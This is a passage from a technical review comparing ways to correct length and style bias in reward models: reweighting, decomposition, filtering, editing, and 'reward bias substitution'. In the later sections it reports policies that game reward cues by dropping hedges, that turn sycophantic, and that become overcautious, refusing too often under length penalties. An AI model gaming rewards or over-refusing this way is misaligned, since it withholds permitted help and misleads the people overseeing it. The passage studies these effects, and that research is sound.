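Ordinary extra data accounts for 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On style tricks, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary pairs for any of the three models. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs beat ordinary pairs by four to five points for the two older reward models, but hardly at all for the newer one. When an experiment fine-tunes on new pairs without an ordinary-data control, as that of Bharadwaj and colleagues did, gains attributed to the rewriting may come from the extra training.

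### Weighting each pair by its measured effect

Patterning changes the weight of each preference pair without changing its text. Balancing sets the weights by length, but Wang and colleagues set them by measuring each pair's effect on the reward model's performance on RM-Bench.

They first train an ordinary reward model, here Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs. Then they continue with noise added to the updates, which gives 400 slightly different versions of the network near the original. If the versions with a lower loss on pair $j$ also tend to have a lower loss on RM-Bench Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The susceptibility of test loss $\phi_i$ to pair $j$ expresses this as a covariance over the versions:

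$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. A target vector $d\mu$ states the desired change in each test loss. The main target is $(2,-1,-2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard, which asks for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on the other two. The new weights are

$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\,\big(\chi^{\dagger}d\mu\big)_j .$$

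The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest overall change in weights that would produce the target if effects stayed proportional to the changes. The strength $\alpha$ is set by trial and error, and at the chosen value the changes are too large for that assumption to hold, so the formula gives only the direction in which to change the weights. The weight is negative for 5.3% of pairs, and training swaps the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

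| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| The same, short-refusal pairs reset | 76.7 | 70.7 | 57.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so overall accuracy barely changed and the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Removing a style bonus should have roughly this effect. But the team used RM-Bench both to set the target and to test the result, and also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither score is fully independent.

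The results behind these averages also varied widely. In chat, Easy and Hard accuracy ended up almost equal, at about 66%. In code, nothing changed, and Hard accuracy stayed at 29%. The worst result was on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer and Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. Answering takes more words than refusing, so the reweighting had wrongly treated this difference in length as bias. Resetting the weights to 1 brought accuracy back up to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard. Setting a separate target for each of five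 categories and three difficulty levels also avoided the drop, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score more and reversed 18% of the labels.

In one run, the team based the weights only on the difference in word count, at a strength matched to patterning. Hard accuracy reached 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and RewardBench 2 accuracy dropped by 9.4 points. They did not tune the strength of this baseline, so a milder version might have come closer to patterning's results. Patterning's weights correlate only weakly with the difference in word count (−0.23).

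Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new target requires retraining. Reusing the weights for other models avoids repeating the measurement. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 13.6 for the 27-billion-parameter one, again with similar losses on Easy. For Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

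Large-scale curation has avoided the trade-off between Easy and Hard, but it used far more data. Skywork-Reward-V2 selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues used. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scores 86.5% on Hard also reaches 97.0% on Easy and 95.0% on Normal. The rise on all three suggests better judgement of content as well as less attention to style. The base model matters too, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version in the same series reaches only 70.1% on Hard.

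## Decompositions and data fixes tested on the same models

A gain measured on one base model with one preference dataset may not carry over to another, so the fairest comparisons use the same model and dataset for every method. Four papers come close to doing that. In each, the researchers who ran the comparison also developed one of the methods.

| Run by | Own method | Rivals | Base model | Preference data |
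|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | DIR | Product of experts, length penalty, ALBM, InfoRM | Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork |
| Zhao and colleagues | FiMi-RM | Length penalty, ODIN | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | rm-static |
| Liu and colleagues | BiasReducer | Borrowed responses, cue rewrites | Five finished reward models | Skywork |
| Wang and colleagues | Patterning | Weights based on length alone | Gemma 2 9B | Skywork |

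In the first three, the paper's own method has the best average. Researchers know their own method's settings better than those of other methods, so a narrow win is weak evidence that their method is better. Comparisons among the other methods are less affected by this problem.

### Five corrections after PPO

Li and colleagues used each reward model to train two policies with PPO on 20,000 general prompts. The policies started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already gone through preference training, and an older Llama 3 model trained only to follow instructions. They tested the trained policies on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The ordinary reward model is probably the released Skywork model, which has the same base and training data.

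The second column is recalculated without TriviaQA and RACE, for reasons given below. The last column is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval against a GPT-4 model.

| Reward model used in PPO | Instruct, nine tests | Instruct, seven tests | Older model, nine tests | Instruct, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 62.83 | 66.6 | 55.68 | – |
| Ordinary | 63.31 | 66.7 | 56.94 | 13.2% |
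| Product of experts | 63.14 | 65.7 | 57.85 | 11.4% |
| Length penalty | 61.36 | 60.9 | 56.54 | – |
| InfoRM | 62.80 | 67.1 | 55.34 | 11.0% |
| ALBM | 63.92 | 66.3 | 57.72 | 10.6% |
| DIR | 66.20 | 68.3 | 59.25 | 19.7% |

The product of experts did no better than the ordinary reward model on the Instruct policy. On the older policy it gained 0.9 points, and more than half of that came from IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as word limits. On AlpacaEval it scored lower than the ordinary reward model with both policies.

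TriviaQA and RACE distort the nine-test averages. The Instruct policy's scores range from 30.6 to 55.9 on TriviaQA and from 53.9 to 78.9 on RACE. A short round of PPO on general prompts can hardly add or remove that much knowledge, so the differences probably come from how each policy phrases its answers. TriviaQA alone accounts for three quarters of DIR's gain over the starting model. Without these two tests, DIR's lead over the ordinary reward model shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.6, and most of the remaining lead comes from IFEval.

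DIR also did best when a judge compared whole answers. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, its Instruct policy beat the starting model 56.9% of the time, compared with 51.3% for both the ordinary reward model and the product of experts. These percentages are consistent with 160 comparisons, which would give each a standard error of about four points. DIR's lead on AlpacaEval is more convincing, but length control lowered its win rate there from 31.3% to 19.7%, so its answers were probably still longer than the reference answers.

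Some of DIR's success with policies may come from judging content better rather than from resisting style. DIR and ALBM have the same accuracy on RM-Bench Hard (47.9%), but DIR is more accurate on Normal, where style is matched (73.6% against 71.5%).

The length penalty did worst on the Instruct policy, where it lowered scores on mathematics, general knowledge and coding by seven to ten points. Li and colleagues used the common penalty of 0.001 per unit of length for both policies. A well-tuned penalty helped in Chen and colleagues' tests, so this result is stronger evidence against an untuned penalty than against length penalties in general.

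The same team added DIR's loss to DPO and compared it with the length term of Park and colleagues. Ordinary DPO made both policies worse than their starting points, with win rates of 44.1% for Instruct and 38.6% for the older model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The length term raised these to 46.6% and 41.0%, and DIR to 49.1% and 45.3%. Both corrections shortened the answers slightly. None of the six policies beat its starting model, so the debiasing limited the damage from a poor training set. (For the older model, the printed benchmark average with DIR is 60.12, but the nine scores average 56.34. The gain over ordinary DPO is therefore 3.1 points instead of the printed 6.84.)

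### Was it the same product of experts?

Li and colleagues describe the method of Shen and colleagues as a second head on the reward model that predicts a length score, a description that fits ODIN better. Shen and colleagues used a separate 560-million-parameter network with noisy input and no length target.

The memory figures also suggest that they built a second head rather than a separate model. Their product of experts needed 1.7 GB more per processor than ordinary training, whereas a separate 560-million-parameter model would need about 3 GB in the same set-up, excluding activations. Training time rose by 10%, which is compatible with either design.

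If two linear heads share the same features and train only on the loss of their sum, they are together equivalent to one linear head, and at equal learning rates each receives half of every update. Dropping one leaves roughly half the ordinary reward, including about half its length bonus. Such a model would rank responses almost exactly as the ordinary one does, so scores as close as 63.14 and 63.31 would be expected. If the second head did have a length target, the design would resemble ODIN without the term that pushes length out of the quality head. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the original method.

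### Three length corrections on rm-static

Zhao and colleagues trained each reward model from the same starting point on 30,000 pairs from rm-static. They then used each one for best-of-8 sampling and to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of the model before preference training. The fourth row is calculated from the accuracies and the share of test pairs (58%) in which raters chose the longer response.

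| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | Length penalty | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.1% | 70.5% | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Chosen-longer accuracy | 80.7% | 79.8% | 78.6% | 73.6% |
| Rejected-longer accuracy | 56.9% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Prefers the longer response | 65% | 63% | 63% | 57% |
| Best-of-8: length-controlled win rate | 68.3% | 69.2% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| Best-of-8: mean characters | 638 | 620 | 512 | 543 |
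| DPO: length-controlled win rate | 58.6% | 57.7% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| DPO: mean characters | 1,089 | 980 | 1,044 | 757 |

The four differ little in overall accuracy. The penalty and ODIN removed only a little of the length preference, while FiMi-RM brought it down to about the raters' own level. The pattern is stronger on Gemma 2 9B, where accuracy on pairs where the rejected response is longer rose from 47.6% with ordinary training to 51.8% with the penalty, 56.7% with ODIN and 66.4% with FiMi-RM. FiMi-RM picks the longer response in about 54% of pairs on that model, which is a slight overcorrection if the raters are right.

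The gains for policies are smaller. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so FiMi-RM's 1.2-point lead over ODIN in best-of-8 on Qwen could be due to chance. It also leads in the other three comparisons, by 3.3 points for DPO on Qwen, 3.2 for best-of-8 on Gemma and 1.5 for DPO on Gemma. Its DPO answers are the shortest for both base models.

FiMi-RM is distinctive in fitting a curve to the length bias, but the curve contributes little to these gains. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a straight line, the best-of-8 win rate was 71.7%, which kept about four fifths of the full method's improvement over the ordinary reward model. A polynomial gave 67.1%, which is worse than no correction. Training everything at once instead of in stages gave 71.5%, so the staged training seems to matter about as much as the shape of the curve.

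Further tests on Qwen compared FiMi-RM only with the ordinary reward model. With GRPO, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.8% to 67.4% and shortened the answers from 1,285 to 999 characters. With a mixture of eight preference datasets instead of rm-static, it raised the best-of-8 result from 62.0% to 66.6% but shortened the answers by only 2%.

### Filtering against redesign

Li and colleagues compare ordinary training with a data-side fix (removing biased pairs before training) and two decompositions (format decoupling and DIR). They start with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and add a few with a planted bias. In each added pair, both responses have the same words, and the label prefers the one in bold (0.7% of pairs) or the one laid out as a list (1.4%).

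| | Ordinary | Filtered data | Format decoupling | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers bold | 89.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Prefers lists | 92.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| RewardBench Chat | 98.3 | 92.2 | 97.2 | 93.0 |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 71.4 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| RewardBench Safety | 83.1 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 89.6 |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 85.1 | 81.4 | 89.7 | 92.2 |

All three remedies bring the format preference close to 50%, but filtering has the lowest score in every RewardBench category. Li and colleagues conclude that naive removal weakens the reward model's ability to learn.

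Removing the planted pairs can't explain that drop. There are only about 1,500, and both responses in each pair have the same words, so they contain no information about which content is better. Removing them should leave accuracy unchanged or slightly improve it. The filter may have removed far more, such as genuine pairs in which one answer has a list, since lists are common in this kind of data, or the filtered model may have come from a run with different settings. Neither would be evidence that removing mislabelled pairs is harmful.

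The comparison also seems to be indirect, because the figures for ordinary training and format decoupling exactly match those of Zhang and colleagues and so evidently come from that earlier paper. A difference in base model or training settings would then appear as an advantage for DIR. Its gains of 6.5 to 8.7 points over ordinary training on Chat-Hard and Safety are suspiciously large for a method meant to neutralise 1,500 pairs.

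Filtering was also unusually easy because the bias was planted, so the experimenters knew exactly which pairs had it. In natural data, the formatting alone doesn't show which labels are wrong. The test by Bu and colleagues on WebGPT is closer to practice. In that test, length-balanced data and ODIN gave similar accuracy, both lower than with ordinary training.

### Editing a finished model or training it further

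Liu and colleagues started from five released reward models and compared editing the last layer with two kinds of further training. One used borrowed responses, following RRM, and the other used rewrites that strengthen or weaken particular cues, mixed with ordinary pairs. The table gives average accuracy over the five models. The fixed edit is the one that worked best on the original preference data. For the chosen edits, BiasReducer picks up to four for each test.

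| | Original | Borrowed responses | Cue rewrites | One fixed edit | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 42.9% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 68.0% | 73.9% |

With chosen edits, BiasReducer has the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Borrowed responses do best in the other two, both on JudgeBiasBench. But BiasReducer picks its edits after processing the test responses, without their labels, and neither of the trained models has that advantage. The fixed edit, which is a fairer comparison, still beats borrowed responses on the first two benchmarks but does 3.6 points worse on the third, which covers cues such as appeals to authority and sentiment as well as length.

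Those first two benchmarks also favour any method that overshoots, so JudgeBiasBench may be a better comparison of the approaches. The lead over borrowed responses there is only 2.3 points.

RRM was also at a disadvantage. Its designers trained a reward model on borrowed responses from the start, while Liu and colleagues used them to fine-tune models that had already learned biases. The results therefore apply to fixing a released reward model, and it is still unclear whether editing beats RRM for someone who can train from scratch.

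### Patterning and SteerRM

Wang and colleagues compare patterning's gain of 14.2 points on RM-Bench Hard with the best gains reported in the SteerRM paper, which are 10.3 points in its main test and 13.2 when the examples for finding formatting features came from RM-Bench itself. The reward models differ, and the one on which SteerRM gained 10.3 points started at 33.9%, so it had more room to improve. Patterning also lowered the score on Easy by 14.0 points, compared with 5.5 for SteerRM on the model where it gained 10.3 points on Hard.

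Both methods have results for reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, which allows a closer comparison. The table pairs the results of Wang and colleagues with those of Sun and colleagues. The reward models still come from different training runs, and the patterning experiments reused weights computed on Gemma 2 9B.

| RM-Bench accuracy (%), before → after | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
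| Llama 3.1 8B, SteerRM | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, patterning | 86.2 → 84.2 | 71.5 → 71.2 | 46.6 → 49.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SteerRM | 87.6 → 83.3 | 68.2 → 68.1 | 39.1 → 44.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, patterning | 85.8 → 68.1 | 67.2 → 65.9 | 41.5 → 57.6 |

The starting points are similar, so this comparison is more useful than the headline comparison. SteerRM does better on Llama. On Gemma, patterning makes a much larger change, but it loses more on Easy than it gains on Hard. SteerRM gains more on Hard than it loses on Easy with both base models.

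DIR can be compared with these models because its reward model also uses Llama 3.1 8B and Skywork data. At its usual strength it scores 88.9% on Easy and 47.9% on Hard, about the same as the two uncorrected Llama models above. At ten times that strength, Hard accuracy rises to 64.4%, while Easy falls to 74.9% and Normal to 71.3%. This shift is bigger than SteerRM's, but RewardBench accuracy also drops significantly. Differences in Hard accuracy between methods can therefore reflect how strongly each team applied its correction.

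### Costs

The accuracy column gives the change in percentage points from ordinary training or from the uncorrected model. The figures come from different tests, so they show the kind of loss to expect but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Extra parameters in training / in use | What the developer supplies | Settings to tune | Accuracy change | Cues covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
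| Length penalty | None / none | Response lengths | Price per token | +0.3 (rm-static) | Length |
| Product of experts | 560 million / none | Nothing | Size gap, noise, learning rates | +0.6 (HH) | Whatever the bias expert learns |
| ODIN | One linear head / none | Token counts | Two loss weights | −0.1 (rm-static), −4.3 (WebGPT) | Length |
| ALBM | Length head and prompt analyser / the same | Token counts | Loss weights | +1.0 (WebGPT) | Length, by prompt |
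| FiMi-RM | 6,400 / none | Token counts | Length of each stage | −0.4 (rm-static) | Length |
| DIR | Small classifier per cue / none | A label per pair | Strength | −5.3 to +8.7 (RewardBench, format test) | Any labelled cue |
| BiasReducer | Small encoder / none | Measurements and rewrites for each cue | Accuracy budget, number of edits | Up to −2 allowed | Seven named cues |
| SteerRM | None / about 1 billion per edited layer | 500 rewritten pairs, ready-made autoencoders | Number of features, layers | −1.0 (RM-Bench Normal) | Markdown, politeness |
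| Filtering | None / none | A way to spot biased pairs | Filter rule | −3.7 to −7.6 (RewardBench), cause unclear | Whatever the filter detects |
| Borrowed responses | None / none | A first reward model | Filter threshold | +3.6 (RewardBench) | Features of the response alone |
| Patterning | None / none | A benchmark that varies the cue | Target, strength | −1.4 (RewardBench 2) | Whatever the benchmark varies |

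SteerRM needs no training, but it takes more compute to use than the other methods. The autoencoder that Sun and colleagues cite for layer 3 has 131,072 features, and each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. Its encoder and decoder therefore have about 1.1 billion parameters in total, and both have to run on every response the reward model scores. Editing the last layer adds no compute during scoring.

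Li and colleagues took 50 minutes to train an ordinary reward model on eight processors, 55 to train their product of experts and 67 to train DIR. ALBM took 78 minutes according to their table and 68 according to their text. FiMi-RM is the only one of these methods that saves time, cutting an epoch from 43 minutes to 32, because it reserves some of the data for the small fitting network and trains the reward model itself on only about 63% of the batches.

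Patterning took 2,000 processor-hours to measure the effect of every pair, about 300 times what Li and colleagues used to train an ordinary reward model of similar size on nearly the same data. Reusing the weights on related models spreads that computation across them.

### Missing comparisons

These papers omit many obvious comparisons. Zhao and colleagues tested ODIN but not DIR or ALBM, and Li and colleagues tested ALBM but not ODIN or FiMi-RM. DIR and FiMi-RM both reportedly handle curved length effects that ODIN misses, but neither paper compares the two methods. None of the tests compares the original product of experts, which has a separate small network, with ODIN or FiMi-RM.

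Comparisons between data fixes and model design are scarcer still. None of these papers trains both a length decomposition and a reward model with borrowed responses from scratch on the same pairs. Liu and colleagues did not compare BiasReducer with other ways of correcting a finished model, such as SteerRM or post-hoc calibration. None of the papers applies a decomposition to already balanced or filtered data, although a developer could easily do both. Such a test would show whether the decomposition removes bias that the data fix missed or overcorrects the reward model.

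## What happens to the other cues when one is removed

Most tests of these methods measure the cue the method is meant to remove. A reward model usually rewards several cues, and training against the corrected score can push a policy towards another of them. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

### How a correction passes its own test

They model a common kind of correction as a projection. A developer lists some measurable features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, such as length and expressed confidence, and collects a set of responses, the audit data. Least squares then finds the weighted sum $\sum_i g_i\phi_i$ that comes closest to the reward on those data. To correct for feature $i$, the developer subtracts its term:

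$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

If the developer refits the weights on the same data, the weight on feature $i$ is exactly zero and all the others are unchanged. Least squares guarantees this for any reward model, so a test of that weight on the audit data will always pass. The test also provides no information about the answers a policy will give after training on $r'$.

Suppose the starting policy's answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from its average. Longer answers hedge more and are somewhat better, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The reward model gives one point per unit of each feature, although only quality matters. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy's average for a feature is the points per unit for that feature, plus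 the points per unit for each other feature multiplied by the correlation between the two.

| | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per unit, original reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Points per unit, corrected reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy average, original reward | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Policy average, corrected reward | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The reward model gives confidence the same number of points as before, but average confidence doubles because the length bonus no longer favours longer answers, which hedge more. Quality falls because the length bonus had also favoured better answers. If the correlation between length and confidence were +0.5 instead, correcting for length would reduce both biases, and confidence would fall from 1.5 to 1.0.

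Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes by what happens to true quality and to the other unwanted cues.

| True quality | Other unwanted cues unchanged | Another unwanted cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The classification ignores which way the other cue changes, so a welcome drop in overconfidence would also count as substitution. A correction can therefore fail to count as a "success" even if it makes no bias worse.

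### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then asked the trained models to answer free-form general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and give the probability that each answer was right.

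| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers dropped after pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. The steady MMLU scores suggest that the policies had not lost knowledge in general. Sycophancy, shown in the last row, did not change significantly.

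Making answers shorter could plausibly also make them more confident, because hedging takes words. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some answers and scored them with five reward models, including the one used here. All five scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, and accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. A policy that stops hedging therefore avoids both the length penalty and the penalty for hedging.

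However, confidence explains only a small part of the damage. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the policies began to rely more on confidence to earn reward. The policies may instead have learned to answer less carefully, which would be closer to overcorrection. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

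The penalties were strong relative to the length bias. Unpenalised training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, and the 4-point penalty made answers shorter than they were before training. With that penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to establish with four seeds. The harm was clear at 8 points, where answers were well below their original length. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against heavy penalties than against carefully tuned ones.

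Other cues could also take the place of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite PPO experiments by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which policies trained with a length penalty became overcautious and refused too often, though Miao and colleagues showed this only through examples. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could encourage flattery, though it did not measurably do so in the GRPO runs.

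### Length corrections on finished reward models

A length correction can also strengthen another cue within the reward itself. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) tested an early OpenAssistant reward model on solutions to programming problems. They used unit tests to determine which solutions were correct and edited only the comments and documentation. The reward model chose the correct solution 61.5% of the time when only that solution had comments, and 50.7% when only the buggy one did.

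Weon and Kang then subtracted the part of the score that a set of surface features could predict. This reduced the 10.8-point gap to 3.7 points and barely changed the margins between correct and buggy code. None of their corrections for length alone closed the gap, and such a correction could increase the preference for comments. This could happen if scores fall with length across the dataset but rise with comments, because removing the apparent length penalty would then give commented code extra points. The fuller correction was also unreliable on three new styles of comment. It overshot for one, reduced the preference for another and increased it for the third.

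Lamparth and colleagues retested two published length corrections in best-of-N sampling on AlpacaEval prompts. One was post-hoc calibration, and the other was mechanistic reward shaping, which projects a length direction out of the last hidden state. Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. The table gives the correlations within prompts, which matter for best-of-N, and the length-controlled win rates against selection with the uncorrected reward model.

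| | DeBERTa | AllenAI Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uncorrected | 0.168 | −0.061 | 0.134 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| Correlation, calibration | 0.048 | −0.099 | −0.065 | −0.138 | −0.228 |
| Correlation, projection | 0.005 | −0.011 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Win rate, calibration | 50.4% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 51.2% |
| Win rate, projection | 54.4% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 51.8% |

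After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, and three of them had a larger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, calibration instead shifted preference towards longer answers. The AllenAI model's correlation between reward and length rose from 0.030 to 0.146, and the accuracy of its selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Calibration ran at its default strength for every model, so tuning it for each one might have avoided some of these problems.

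The AllenAI column also suggests caution about the within-prompt measure, because the projection brought that correlation close to zero but gave the worst win rate in the table. The test did not track other cues, so it cannot show whether the projection removed useful information or made another bias more important.

### What audit scores cannot guarantee

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on audit data can always distinguish success from substitution and overcorrection. Their proof changes only the starting policy, keeping the audit data, the reward model, the correction and the true measure of quality fixed. With four starting policies, the same correction leads to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. Every audit score is identical in all four cases, even one computed using the true measure of quality. Accuracies on RM-Bench and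 RewardBench are such scores.

The proof uses linear rewards and normally distributed features, which is enough to show that such cases exist. It also requires audit data that differ from the starting policy's own answers. A developer who audits on the starting policy's answers and knows $\beta$ can estimate what training will do by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ (rescaled for each prompt). This works badly when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

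Audit scores can still help predict policy performance, although the theorem rules out a guarantee. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO.

A second theorem shows that the outcome can be identified by measuring true quality and every unwanted cue in the policy's answers, with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of unwanted cues, and preference data supply neither. In practice, such a test can rule out substitution only among the cues it measures.

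None of the 30 papers on bias correction that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough to show success in this sense. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-N retest above. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated set of other cues. The remaining thirteen did not measure policy quality. No paper measured how confident its policies' answers were.

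For future work, they ask developers to:

- run best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning with the original and corrected reward models, from at least two different starting models;
- report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness, using a judge that is independent of the reward model;
- report the spread of reward scores before and after, because shrinking the scores has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty.

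The original product of experts work partly meets these requirements. Shen and colleagues trained policies from three starting models and reported the lengths of their outputs, and human raters preferred the main expert's policy to the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues tested quality more thoroughly with ODIN, using both GPT-4 and human judges to compare policies at the same average length, but they used only one starting model. Neither team reported whether its policies became more confident or more sycophantic, and a rater who cannot check the facts might reward extra confidence.

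The BiasReducer tests come closer, because they measure quality, verbosity and sycophancy in policies from two model families. But BiasReducer's edits can target several cues at once, so a fall in sycophancy does not show what happens to a cue left uncorrected.

### When shorter wrong answers win

Curating the training data can also overcorrect. In the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, the newer reward models that ranked short wrong solutions above padded correct ones had been trained on data curated against verbosity. The wrong solutions were about as long as the concise correct ones (184 and 171 words on average), so the extra errors the models made when the correct solution was padded come mainly from the padding. A reward model can reasonably rank the shorter of two correct solutions higher, but it should not rank a wrong solution above a correct one for being shorter.

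Lamparth and colleagues read the result as overcorrection, but acknowledge that substitution would also fit, since nobody measured the other cues.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. Sometimes the correction is too strong, and a weaker one would improve the policy. In other cases the cue carries useful information, and removing any of it does harm. In the worked example, removing a fraction $c$ of the length bonus gives an average quality of $1.3 - 0.3c$, so every correction makes the answers worse. They recommend training policies at several correction strengths to find out which case applies.

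### A habit or a considered judgement

A correction also needs a target, and preference labels may not contain enough information to set one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that a rater chooses one response over another as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^{*}.$$

Here $\Delta^{*}$ is the difference in value that the rater would find on careful reflection, $\beta$ is the attention the rater gives it (not the KL weight), and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a preference for familiar formats.

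Suppose answer A is better by 0.5, but raters by default add 0.8 for answer B's familiar format. With $\beta = 1$, they choose B 57% of the time (log-odds of 0.3). A reward model fits this exactly by scoring B 0.3 points higher. If attention is constant and each format always adds the same amount, a Bradley–Terry model can fit every comparison perfectly. A good fit is therefore no evidence that raters prefer a format after consideration rather than by default.

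Uneven attention is easier to detect. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Xing found that the sums for Chatbot Arena votes differed from zero by more than chance would explain. A consistent preference for one format leaves the sum at zero, so this check would miss the bias that most style corrections target.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models used as judges. It models an answer's apparent quality as $\theta_i + c\,x_i$, where $\theta_i$ is its real quality, $x_i$ is 1 if it has elaborate wording and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the judge's bias toward such wording. Raising $\theta_i$ by $\delta$ for every elaborate answer and lowering $c$ by $\delta$ leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, all values of $c$ fitted equally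 well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Similarly, two jointly trained experts can divide a length bonus in any proportion without changing their combined predictions.

Standard software still returns a value for $c$ because it assumes that quality and wording are unrelated. Xu and colleagues found that the resulting correction improved rankings when the true correlation was low, but made them worse once the correlation passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

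Subtracting everything that a cue predicts has the same weakness. If a reward model measured quality perfectly, and quality had a correlation of 0.6 with length, removing the part of the score that length predicts linearly would remove 36% of the variance in quality and lower the score's correlation with quality from 1 to 0.8. Weon and Kang saw this trade-off in tests of question answering and language inference. Wherever their correction improved agreement with human labels on examples where surface features were misleading, it reduced agreement over the full set.

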